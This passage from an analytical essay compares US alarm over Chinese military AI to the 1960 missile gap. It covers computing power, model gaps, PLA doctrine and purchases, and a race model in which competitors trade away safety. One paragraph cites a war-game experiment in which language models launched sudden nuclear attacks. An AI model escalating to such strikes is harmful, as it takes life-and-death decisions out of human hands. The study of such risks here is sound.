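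Soviet records opened much later show that the government had other worries. The historian Tim Naftali, speaking on the same panel as Kaplan, described Politburo members discussing how many floors to put on apartment buildings whose balconies kept collapsing. Soviet leaders feared an American attack and were short of money, so Khrushchev bluffed. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. By June two of the CIA's missile analysts had accepted his claim as fact.

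### Who pressed the alarm

The Air Force had the most to gain from high estimates, since more Soviet missiles were a reason to buy more American ones. Someone in the service leaked its estimates to the press, and the columnist Joseph Alsop campaigned on them. Senators Stuart Symington, Henry Jackson, Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy took up the issue, and Kennedy used it in his 1960 campaign for president. President Eisenhower had better information but could not use it in public without revealing the U-2. After McNamara later blamed the "myth" on emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon, Kennedy joked about his own part in it on a secret White House recording.

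When people with budgets at stake give an estimate, their motive is a reason to ask for the evidence, but not to ignore the estimate, because the motive doesn't show which way the number is wrong. The Army and Navy had reasons to play down Soviet missiles, because the money for answering them would mostly go to the Air Force. Kaplan says this is why few people took their low figures seriously. Yet their figures were the closest to the truth. In June 1961 they put current Soviet strength at "a few".

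### What officials said in 2026

Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on both the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, gave the most specific recent warning. At the Reagan National Defense Forum in December, he said China was building its own version of the Joint Fires Network, an American project to connect sensors and weapons across the services. He said AI had entered this Chinese network over the past year "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick, 2026, *China’s Surging AI-Fueled ‘Kill Web’ Battle Networks*).

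AI would help a kill web process sensor data quickly enough to hit a moving target. To hit an aircraft carrier from a thousand miles away, a force has to find the ship, tell it apart from other traffic, choose a weapon and pass the position to the launcher. At 30 knots, the carrier covers seven or eight nautical miles in a quarter of an hour, so the force has to keep sending the missile new positions in flight. Satellites, aircraft, ships and radars produce more data than people can sort at that speed, so software does much of the sorting.

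Rounds began by saying he was going "one step farther" than Adm. Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, who had just spoken of being surprised. Paparo was talking about the "brazenness" of a Chinese test of a weapon in space, which the US believes was a missile interceptor, and was not endorsing Rounds's claim about AI.

Rounds also said that war "could happen a lot more quickly" now that AI is entering these networks. The US is building such a network too, so his warning supports both keeping up with China and talking to Beijing about how the two networks might interact in a crisis.

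As a member of the Intelligence Committee, Rounds can see secret evidence, but he gave no figures. The forecasters of 1960 predicted a number of launchers by a certain date, so people could later see that they were wrong. Rounds said "faster than we could have imagined" without saying what people had imagined. A checkable claim would state how long Chinese units take to get from spotting a ship to aiming at it, how many units can do so, and how well the system works under jamming.

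Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said at a Breitbart event in Washington in August that American military and economic superiority would be in danger if the US did not lead in AI. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti quoted him in translation in *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026), whose headline says that China could overtake the US. In the quoted remarks, Michael described what would follow from losing the lead but did not estimate how likely that was.

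In June Senator Jim Banks and Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said they were concerned that China was eroding America's lead. Mast called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the contest (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). Their concern about a shrinking lead differs from the usual memory of the missile gap, in which Americans thought they were already behind. It is closer to what officials said at the time. In 1959 Eisenhower's defence secretary told Congress that the Soviets could have three times as many missiles "in the near future". Both alarms are mainly forecasts, which can be wrong even if everyone agrees about the present.

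Some of the people giving warnings now also have interests at stake. Horacio Rozanski, who stressed the importance of AI in long-range kill webs on the same panel as Rounds, runs Booz Allen, a defence contractor that specialises in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* follows the careers of the people behind President Biden's October 2022 limits on chip exports to China. Several had overlapped at a Washington think tank and the White House science office. One of them, Tarun Chhabra, now works for Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies. As with the Army and Navy, these interests don't make the warnings false, and some of the same people have published evidence that outsiders can check.

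### Computing power

How close China is depends on whether one looks at its computing power, its models or its armed forces' use of AI.

Computing power is where China is furthest behind. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*Geopolitics of AI*). The Huawei site runs on the company's own Ascend chips.

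The comparison is between two sites, so it mostly indicates how large a model each country could train in one place. For China as a whole, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of around 20 million worldwide. It puts China's share at about an eighth. That is much higher than the 7% in the site comparison might suggest, because it includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad over the internet, both of which Washington can try to cut off.

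China's own production is far weaker. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026. Nvidia also gets almost three times as much computing out of each gigabyte, so its total output is about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much memory and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which would make its output about 100 times Huawei's. If Huawei then smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

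American policy and Chinese software could both change this picture. Selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* found that Chinese chips were catching up in their specifications, but that the software developers need to use them was unstable and poorly documented. Better software would make the existing chips more useful.

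Even committed hawks accept that China trails in hardware and in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other AI products are built on. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which argues that China wants to slow everyone else down while it speeds up, wrote in July that Beijing "correctly understands" it is behind in both.

### Model quality

The gap between models is much smaller, with estimates ranging from about two to nine months. Jake Sullivan put it at about six months. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* gives three to six months for the best open Chinese models and cites an Epoch AI figure closer to seven. Chhabra spoke of six to nine months in Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*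 gives the lowest estimate, about two or three months, down from 12 to 14.

The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. A Chinese model can match an American one on mathematics problems and fall well short on long programming jobs. Laboratories in both countries can also keep their best models private. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec cautioned in The Cipher Brief that the public numbers may be incomplete.

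A range of two to nine months is still narrow compared with the errors of 1960, and it supports the claim that China is close. But a lag in months is a poor measure of military danger. Chhabra pointed out that a steady gap becomes more worrying as models improve, because eventually even a model six months behind can do serious harm. If both sides' models can find holes in a power company's network, the Chinese model puts the company at risk even if the American one is better at finding them.

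The same reasoning limits what the US gains from its lead. Once a model is good enough to recognise ships in satellite images, a better one adds less. The Cipher Brief calls the gap militarily meaningless because armed forces take years to turn new AI into an advantage on the battlefield. That may be too strong for cyber operations, where a new model can be useful in days, but it is much more convincing for a network of radars, satellites and missile batteries.

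### Use in the field

A country can trail in chips and models and still lead in the weapons it has ready. In 1940 many French tanks had thicker armour and better guns than German ones, but the Germans had put radios in theirs and massed them for attack. To run a kill web near its own coast, China needs good sensors, plenty of missiles, reliable links and officers who have practised with them. The AI that sorts the data probably does not have to be the best in the world, and running it takes far less computing power than training a frontier model. Rozanski said builders of such a network would want Nvidia's advanced chips, but they would need only a small part of the millions that ChinaTalk counted.

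In September 1961, US intelligence agencies slashed their estimate of Soviet ICBMs but confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. West Germans had good reason to fear Soviet missiles even though the missile gap was a myth. Likewise, China could be well behind the US in AI overall and still have the better network for a war around Taiwan, where American ships would have to operate far from home.

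China's military AI may be less capable than some estimates suggest. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, so its officers have had no recent chance to learn which of their systems fail in combat. The US, by contrast, has used AI at scale against Iran. PLA authors' writing about the PLA's own problems is also relevant.

Outsiders can't settle this question by counting, however. Epoch AI can estimate the supply of chips from customs and production data, and anyone can test a published model. Nobody outside the PLA can do the same for a kill web, because an update that lets existing radars and missile batteries share data may leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. An exercise in which everything works could mislead observers as the SS-6 tests did. On this question, which matters most in a war, American analysts are in a position more like that of 1959 than of September 1961.

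Vagle's analogy fits best when officials infer a narrow gap in military power from a narrow gap in AI models. It gives less support for calm, because the missing evidence could as easily show a strong Chinese force as a weak one.

### When estimates are too low

Intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals. In July 1949 American analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one the following month. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model close to the best American one then on sale, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day because investors had not expected a Chinese model of that quality. DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia chips, and its release did not change the gap in chip-making.

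In the estimate of September 1961, US analysts acknowledged errors of both kinds. They had counted far too many Soviet ICBMs and underestimated how many medium-range missiles the Soviets wanted. Penkovsky warned that year that the Soviet Union would eventually have a great many ICBMs, and by the early 1970s it had about 1,500 launchers. The alarmists were wrong about the date, which was what mattered in deciding how fast to build in 1960.

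Kennedy defended his own alarm by saying that in an uncertain age he wanted the country "to err on the side of security". The usual argument for this is that underestimating a rival is the worse error, because a government that does so may lose a war, while one that overestimates its rival wastes money.

The missile gap shows that overestimating an adversary can do more than waste money. The US went on to build 1,000 ICBMs. Kennedy asked McNamara why he had to buy so many when the Soviets had so few, and the answer was largely political. Kaplan thinks the build-up may have spurred the Soviets to match it, though he notes that others believe they would have done so anyway. In October 1961 Kennedy sent McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, to announce American superiority in a speech that the president had edited line by line, according to Reeves in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*.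 Naftali argues that the announcement pushed Khrushchev, who now knew his bluff had failed, into the risks that led to the Cuban missile crisis. The Kennedys had a private channel to Khrushchev, but in the records Naftali has seen, nobody suggested using it to deliver the message instead.

Another calculation with invented numbers shows when it makes sense to err on the side of security. Suppose that being unprepared for a strong Chinese force causes a loss of 5 units, and that preparing prevents this loss but causes a loss of 1 unit whether or not the force exists. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance that the force exists is above 1 in 5. If preparing means rushing unreliable systems into service, and the added accidents raise the loss from preparing to 3 units, the chance has to be above 3 in 5. Evidence that is good enough to justify ordinary preparation may therefore be much too weak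 to justify rushing.

If Rounds is right about Chinese kill webs, for example, the US Navy needs decoys, jammers and more places to base its aircraft. It should probably buy them on the word of a senator who has seen the intelligence, at the risk of wasting some money if he is wrong. But if the same warning led the US to field its own kill web without testing it, that system could fire on the wrong ship, whether or not he was right.

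## What Chinese officers and analysts write about the same race

Writing by Chinese officers and analysts only partly supports the premise that China will race whatever the United States does. It suggests that China would keep developing military AI if the US slowed down. But it also suggests that China would move faster if the US sped up, because these writers repeatedly cite American progress as a reason to hurry.

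### Intelligentized warfare in doctrine and planning

The PLA describes its modernization as three overlapping stages. Mechanization gives it modern ships, aircraft and vehicles in large numbers. Informatization connects them and turns what they detect into data. Intelligentization adds AI to sort the data, advise commanders and run some of the weapons. For example, buying a radar truck is mechanization, linking it to other radars is informatization, and adding software that uses all their data to choose which missile battery should fire is intelligentization.

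In 2017 Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentization, which is now central to Chinese military planning. PLA doctrine calls for paralysing an enemy by striking its sensors, communication networks and command systems, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). AI would help find the weak points in those systems. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) noted that the PLA had published no official guidance on how intelligentized warfare would work and kept its definitions vague on purpose.

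In March 2026, China's legislature adopted the outline of a five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Nishanth P (2026), in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, describes the plan as a further push toward this kind of warfare. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* is more cautious. It notes that the plan repeats policies that have existed for years, which suggests that earlier reforms had limited effect, but says the PLA could become much stronger if China carried out the whole plan.

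The PLA's longer-term goals are to be basically modern by 2035 and "world-class" by mid-century. Xi set them years before Hegseth wrote his memo, which is good evidence that China would continue if the US slowed down. But *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes "world-class" as matching or exceeding the US military, so the target moves whenever American forces improve.

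### The falling-behind argument in Chinese

Chinese authors often describe AI as a chance to "overtake on the curve". The phrase comes from motor racing, where a car that is slower on the straight can pass on a bend. Lt. Gen. Liu Guozhi, formerly of the commission that runs the PLA, used it in 2017 when he called intelligentization a "rare opportunity". Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, went further in 2025, writing that the strategy would create "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries, Wang and colleagues report. Someone with that ambition would probably see an American pause as an opening.

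Other authors are more afraid of being on the weaker side of such a gap. In January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, published a full-page essay, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong and Hu (2025) of the PLA's National Defense University. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks. Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer war game. Rong and Hu warned that in a war between unequal opponents the weaker side might get no chance to act. They urged readers to study AGI deeply "so as not to fall behind" and to prepare for an enemy's surprise attack with it.

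Most of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's study thought the US was ahead, which he calls an "inverse anxiety". Scholars at Tsinghua University wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy". Bresnick thinks they probably exaggerated. In May 2026, Yuan concluded in *China and AI-Military Integration* that China had not overtaken the US in military AI but was narrowing the gap rapidly.

American actions add to this anxiety. In April 2026 *PLA Daily* called the use of AI against Iran a "turning point" and urged the PLA to adopt the technology faster, according to Liu, in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*. Qi Haotian of Peking University writes that each country sees the other's new deployments as pressure and spends at least as much to catch up, so both could "win the race but lose security" (Qi, 2026, *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*).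 He thinks this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because both countries also want to use AI to change the balance in their own favour.

If these Chinese officers and analysts are a fair guide, speeding up would make the US safer by less than supporters of that approach expect, and China might not slow down at all if the US did so alone. The claim that falling behind is a greater risk than the technology itself is therefore a reasonable objection to a one-sided pause but a poor argument for racing.

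Chinese officers also have budgets to defend. An author who wants money for a laboratory has the same reason to stress American strength as the US Air Force had to stress Soviet missiles in 1959. Chinese officers' and analysts' articles show that people in the PLA use the argument about falling behind, but not how much it affects PLA spending.

### What Chinese experts doubted in 2020 to 2022

American officials sometimes describe China as a rival with no scruples about using unreliable AI. Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested that view against what Chinese experts wrote for each other. He read 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and analysed the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities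 12. The other 11 were by authors with other affiliations or none listed.

Chinese officers and analysts often complained about practical problems. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA still kept some of its data on paper, where it couldn't be used to train a model. Others complained that the PLA had no recent combat data and that exercises were a poor substitute. Drones produced more video than military networks could carry, and jamming could cut the links. Long-range underwater links were hard to set up at all.

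They had similar doubts about testing. No one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and the PLA lacked common standards even for the tests it could run. Several authors wanted each part of a system tested alone and then together with the others, because a drone that works by itself may fail in a swarm.

Many did not trust the AI itself. They wrote that it could not explain its recommendations or reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and that an enemy could fool it with doctored inputs. Some feared that people would lose control of it and that a crisis would escalate. Most of the writers Bresnick cites expected emerging technologies to harm strategic stability, for instance by encouraging pre-emptive strikes. Still, they generally wanted the PLA to build these systems because they saw them as its best chance of winning.

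Bresnick observes that the Pentagon has many of the same worries about its own AI. His study is good evidence that Chinese specialists know what can go wrong, but weaker evidence of how common the fear of escalation is. Six of his seven search terms paired AI or machine learning with nuclear weapons, deterrence or strategic stability, and people who write about those subjects are more likely than engineers to worry about escalation. The articles are also dated, because they stop in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared.

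### What the PLA has written and bought since

Wang and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Most were about improving weapons and shortening the time between finding a target and hitting it. The Chinese writers still complained about scarce data and poorly trained users, and they had new worries about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Some warned of "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only the options the software offers.

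The RAND team found little on escalation or on AI that escapes human control. It suggests that PLA researchers may not appreciate these risks, may discuss them only in secret journals, or may leave them to civilian experts. The choice of journals may also be part of the reason, because the team's list includes titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, where one would expect little about crisis diplomacy. The difference between the two studies therefore does not show that the PLA stopped worrying about escalation after 2022.

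In a 2025 essay in a newspaper that soldiers read, Rong and Hu cited an experiment in which language models launched sudden nuclear attacks in a war game. They wrote that an enemy would fear weapons less if AI could not fire them by itself, but that letting it do so would leave life-and-death decisions to machines. They concluded that AI must stay under human control. But the essay's English translator found no visible follow-up, and says that PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

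The PLA's purchases are better evidence of its priorities than essays by Chinese officers and analysts. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to detect American ships and submarines, make and spot deepfakes, and help commanders choose targets. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from more than 200 miles away. Most of the budgets were small, and many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identified 1,560 organisations that won AI-related contracts from the PLA in the same two years.

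Hegseth's projects have six months to produce a first version, so the PLA was already buying at about that pace before his order. This again suggests that China would not wait for the US, but it does not show that the purchases worked. Wang and colleagues found many reports of PLA units using AI in warehouses and training, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of machines. Senator Rounds's claim that AI quickly entered a Chinese kill web over the past year could still be true, because their review ended in July 2025 and such work would probably be secret.

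The PLA's interest in decision software also makes the human control it talks about harder to achieve. It has long complained of "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand orders from above, make their own decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. It hopes AI will make up for these weaknesses. But an officer who needs software to understand a battle would struggle to notice when the software is wrong, so he could approve every strike, as the rules require, and still exercise very little control.

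### China's official position

In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, quoted by Lonergan, China warned of strategic miscalculation, lost trust and "escalation of conflicts". It asked all countries, especially the major powers, to develop military AI prudently. Qi writes that China has since called for military AI to remain safe, reliable and under human control, for rules made through the United Nations, and for countries to avoid an arms race. After Xi met Trump in September 2026, the Chinese government affirmed in its account of the meeting that "AI must be kept under human control".

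That sentence leaves open which decisions a person must make. A commander who switches on a swarm and lets it choose targets could claim to have it under human control. The narrower 2024 pledge that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons is clearer about the decision, but it doesn't cover the software that warns of an attack or recommends a response. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to look for red lines they can both accept (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*).

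Qi argues that the American and Chinese positions are not fundamentally at odds, but his own examples differ. For the US he cites Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the Pentagon develops or fields them. For China he cites initiatives and position papers in which Beijing explains its views to other governments without specifying whose approval a PLA officer needs.

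### Shared concern or a way to slow the US

Beijing may worry about accidents much as Washington does. The experts in Bresnick's study were writing in Chinese for other Chinese specialists, so they had little reason to feign concern for foreign readers, and criticising the PLA can damage a career. Caution also serves China's own interests. The PLA has little combat experience and poor data, so it has a lot to fear from its own software, and Beijing would suffer as much as Washington from a war that began with a malfunction. In Xiao and colleagues' collection, Xiao Qian warns that governments may find it hard to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack.

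The other reading, held by the National Institute for Public Policy, is that China's diplomacy aims to slow the US while the PLA proceeds, and there is evidence for it. In 2025 a PLA social media account attacked Google for loosening its limits on military AI and warned the US against "opening Pandora's box", while the PLA was recruiting Chinese companies for the same kind of work. Sun would rather deepen existing principles than rush into substantive military talks. General principles constrain the PLA little, because no Chinese newspaper or court will hold it to them, but American critics of military AI can quote them.

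Some Chinese concerns also give Beijing a reason to race. Yuan reports a fear that American AI will find China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea, leaving China unable to retaliate. For analysts with this fear, the danger is that American AI will work, so better safety testing in the US would increase it.

Much of the evidence that China is acting in bad faith would apply to the US too. Washington promoted responsible military AI abroad while Hegseth was removing "blockers" at home, and a suspicious Chinese analyst could conclude that American diplomacy was a trick. The simpler explanation is that both countries fear accidents and also want to win. On present evidence, this is the most likely explanation of China's behavior, though it is unclear which aim would prevail when the two conflict.

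### Conduct that would help to tell them apart

More statements about human control would be weak evidence that Beijing is sincere, because it would make them either way. More AI purchases wouldn't show that it was insincere, since a sincere government that feared falling behind would also keep buying. The useful signs are actions that would work against China's interests if it only wanted to slow the US.

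| Conduct to watch | If Beijing shares the concern | If Beijing mainly wants to slow the US |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance at talks | PLA officers who work with AI take part | Diplomats come and the PLA stays away |
| The incident channel | China reports its own failures, even embarrassing ones | China asks about American failures and reports few of its own |
| Rules for the PLA | China publishes who must approve an autonomous weapon | China repeats principles and names nobody |
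| Proposed limits | They cover systems the PLA is buying | They fall mostly on American strengths |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. The PLA might stay away from talks out of ordinary secrecy, and China might report a minor failure to hide a major one. A pattern over several years would be more convincing, and China's conduct at the 2024 Geneva talks and its votes on multilateral declarations are part of that record. Beijing will probably apply the same tests to the United States.

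Open sources cannot show what PLA researchers write in secret journals or whether anyone in command reads the public ones. Censorship, by the state or by the writers themselves, may have removed the frankest articles. The purchasing requests that Probasco and colleagues studied left out classified projects and are no longer online. Even a published rule on human control would not show what a commander would do under attack, when he might lose his ships if he waited for approval.

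The hardest thing to learn is what China would do if the US slowed down, because the US has not tried it. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" (ChinaTechNews, *AI becomes the new arms race*, 2026). Gao was objecting to American dominance and did not say what China would do if the US stopped seeking it, so his statement does not prove that China will not stop, though an American who favours racing can quote it that way.

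## Whether a lost lead is permanent, and what racing does to safety

The falling-behind argument is much stronger if the US could never regain a lead it had lost. Chris Brose of Anduril believes this, and Thiessen used his reasoning in a Washington Post column on 17 September 2026. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles during the Cold War, the US could have caught up by building them faster. Brose thinks AI is different because engineers use each generation of it to build the next, so the country with the better AI improves faster and its lead grows until it is "never recoverable". He wants developers to be "as careful about it as humanly possible", but he doesn't think the US can slow down.

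### What AI that builds AI does to a lead

The loop Brose describes has probably begun. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see its early stages in the crucial role coding agents now play in AI engineering. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that AI is speeding up research and that experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as next year. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change much, especially in weapons.

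A feedback loop alone does not make a lead permanent, however. Suppose China were six months ahead and AI improved in the same way in both countries, with better AI always bringing faster progress. The US would reach every level six months after China did, so the delay would stay the same. But the gap in capability would grow, because AI would improve more in each six-month period than in the one before.

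| How often AI capability doubles | Leader's capability after a six-month head start |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 1.4 times the follower's |
| Every three months | 4 times |
| Every month | 64 times |

Brose is therefore right that a small lead could become enormous. But for the US never to recover, either China would have to use its six-month lead to stop the US from following, for example by wrecking its data centres, or the US would have to improve more slowly than China had at the same stage, perhaps because it had fewer chips. At present it is China that is short of chips, so Brose's warning applies more to China than to the US.

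The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a similar objection. Unless superintelligence immediately gave its first owner a decisive advantage, Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely and the US would lose its monopoly, just as its four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb ended when the Soviet Union built one. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter.

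### How followers catch up

So far, followers in AI have caught up quickly, partly by copying. In distillation, a company puts questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The company doesn't have to steal the stronger model or know how it works inside. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites Stanford researchers who used the technique in 2023 to produce a model that followed instructions well. They spent $600, but they relied on Meta's Llama, which had already cost $82,000 to train.

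Elbaum thinks distillation is a major reason why Chinese models have closed in on American ones. The gap between the two countries' best models on Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which answers users prefer, shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% in 2026. User preferences are a poor guide to how well a model would plan an air campaign. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close because of talented staff, loopholes in American export controls, and large-scale distillation. It has an interest in stressing the last two, because it favours tight controls and sells models that Chinese laboratories copy.

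Open release makes catching up easier still. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download them and run the model or build on it. Chips and training methods also improve, so a company that reaches a given level a year late usually pays much less than the first company did.

Some China hawks conclude from this that speed is overrated. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in the Daily Caller (2025) that an American strategy of innovating first would fail because China copies new technology and sells it cheaply at scale. The AI contest, it said, "is a fight, where size matters." The foundation is as alarmed about China as Brose is, but its argument contradicts his. Racing gains the US very little time if China can copy any American advance within months. If China can't, a lead may last,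 but there is less reason to fear that China is about to take it.

The best reply is that companies could copy the leaders only because the leaders sold access to their models. A country that thought it was close to an unassailable lead could keep its best model secret and use it only for research. Elbaum proposes a mild version, in which companies would give the Pentagon new models for a while before releasing them to the public. If China took the lead and kept its best model secret, American companies would be unable to distil it. But they would still have their chips and researchers, and the US could still spy on China's work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union despite wartime secrecy.

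On the evidence so far, a country that lost its lead in AI could probably regain it. That could change if AI came to do most AI research and the leader stopped selling its models, so it is worth watching what the leading laboratories keep to themselves. But this possibility is a weak reason for armed forces to hurry, because deploying a targeting system a year early does little to improve the next frontier model.

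Brose himself, however, told Douthat (2026), in *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, that whatever weapons the US fields will give it only "a fleeting advantage", because enemies adapt. He said that no company's system had worked perfectly in Ukraine from the start, and that those that did work stopped working a week or a few months later. This is consistent with the claim about unrecoverable leads if self-improvement applies to AI research and not to drones. But then that claim is no reason to field drones or targeting software before they are ready.

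### A model of racing and caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how racing affects safety when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

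A team's payoff depends on how the race ends:

- If it wins safely, it gets 1.
- If a rival wins safely, it gets 1 − e.
- If there is a disaster, it gets 0, whoever caused it.

Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader wins with safety s, the laggard gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e). To win instead, the laggard has to make up the whole of Δ by taking fewer precautions than the leader, so it must cut its safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ. The laggard therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

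s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.4 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If e falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%.

The leader accepts a 60% risk of disaster because it knows that being more careful would lead the laggard to take a larger one. Suppose that, at e = 1, the leader chose a safety level of 0.6. The laggard could then win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2, which would mean a disaster about 80% of the time. It would do so because the leader's victory is worth nothing to it, and a one-in-five chance of its own is worth something.

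| Risk of disaster | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Lead of 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Lead of 0.8 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

### What the model implies for the US and China

This table partly supports the case for keeping the US ahead, because a large lead leaves much more room for caution than a narrow one. If China is going to develop powerful AI whatever happens, a wide American lead could make the outcome safer for both countries.

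However, the lead has to be in capability. Better research and limits on the chips China can buy both widen that lead. Skipping tests doesn't, because it raises a team's score by reducing safety without increasing capability. The model therefore supports export controls much better than it supports Hegseth's board for waiving requirements. A leader also has to use its lead to take precautions, because in the model, continuing to cut safety when well ahead only raises the risk of disaster.

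Enmity matters as much as the lead. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same level of enmity, e, but their derivation shows that it is the laggard's e that limits the leader, because the leader cuts safety in response to what the laggard might do. If the US is ahead, how careful it can be depends on how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be.

American leaders have some influence over the level of enmity, e. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman cite this as the kind of statement that gives China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security. A Chinese official who took it at face value would have an e close to 1. Lower enmity would help the side in the lead too. If its lead is 0.4, reducing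 e from 1 to 0.5 raises its expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.8 and the laggard's from 0 to 0.4.

Brose's claim has the opposite effect, because anyone who believes a lost lead is permanent will see a rival's victory as close to ruin. The model can't disprove this belief, and a country facing real ruin would be right to take large risks to avoid it. But if the belief is mistaken, the model implies that both sides will accept a high risk of disaster to prevent something they could have survived.

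### How people behaved in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a similar race. Paired participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each additional round.

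The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players who disliked risk would choose the safe option more often. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the most reliable was that players tended to choose the unsafe option right after their opponent did. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead.

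The paper is named after that second pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and the researchers had not planned to test it. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas in the 2013 model a disaster harms everyone. The experiment gives some reason to expect one side's shortcuts to encourage the other's, but only weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless.

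### What each side knows about the other

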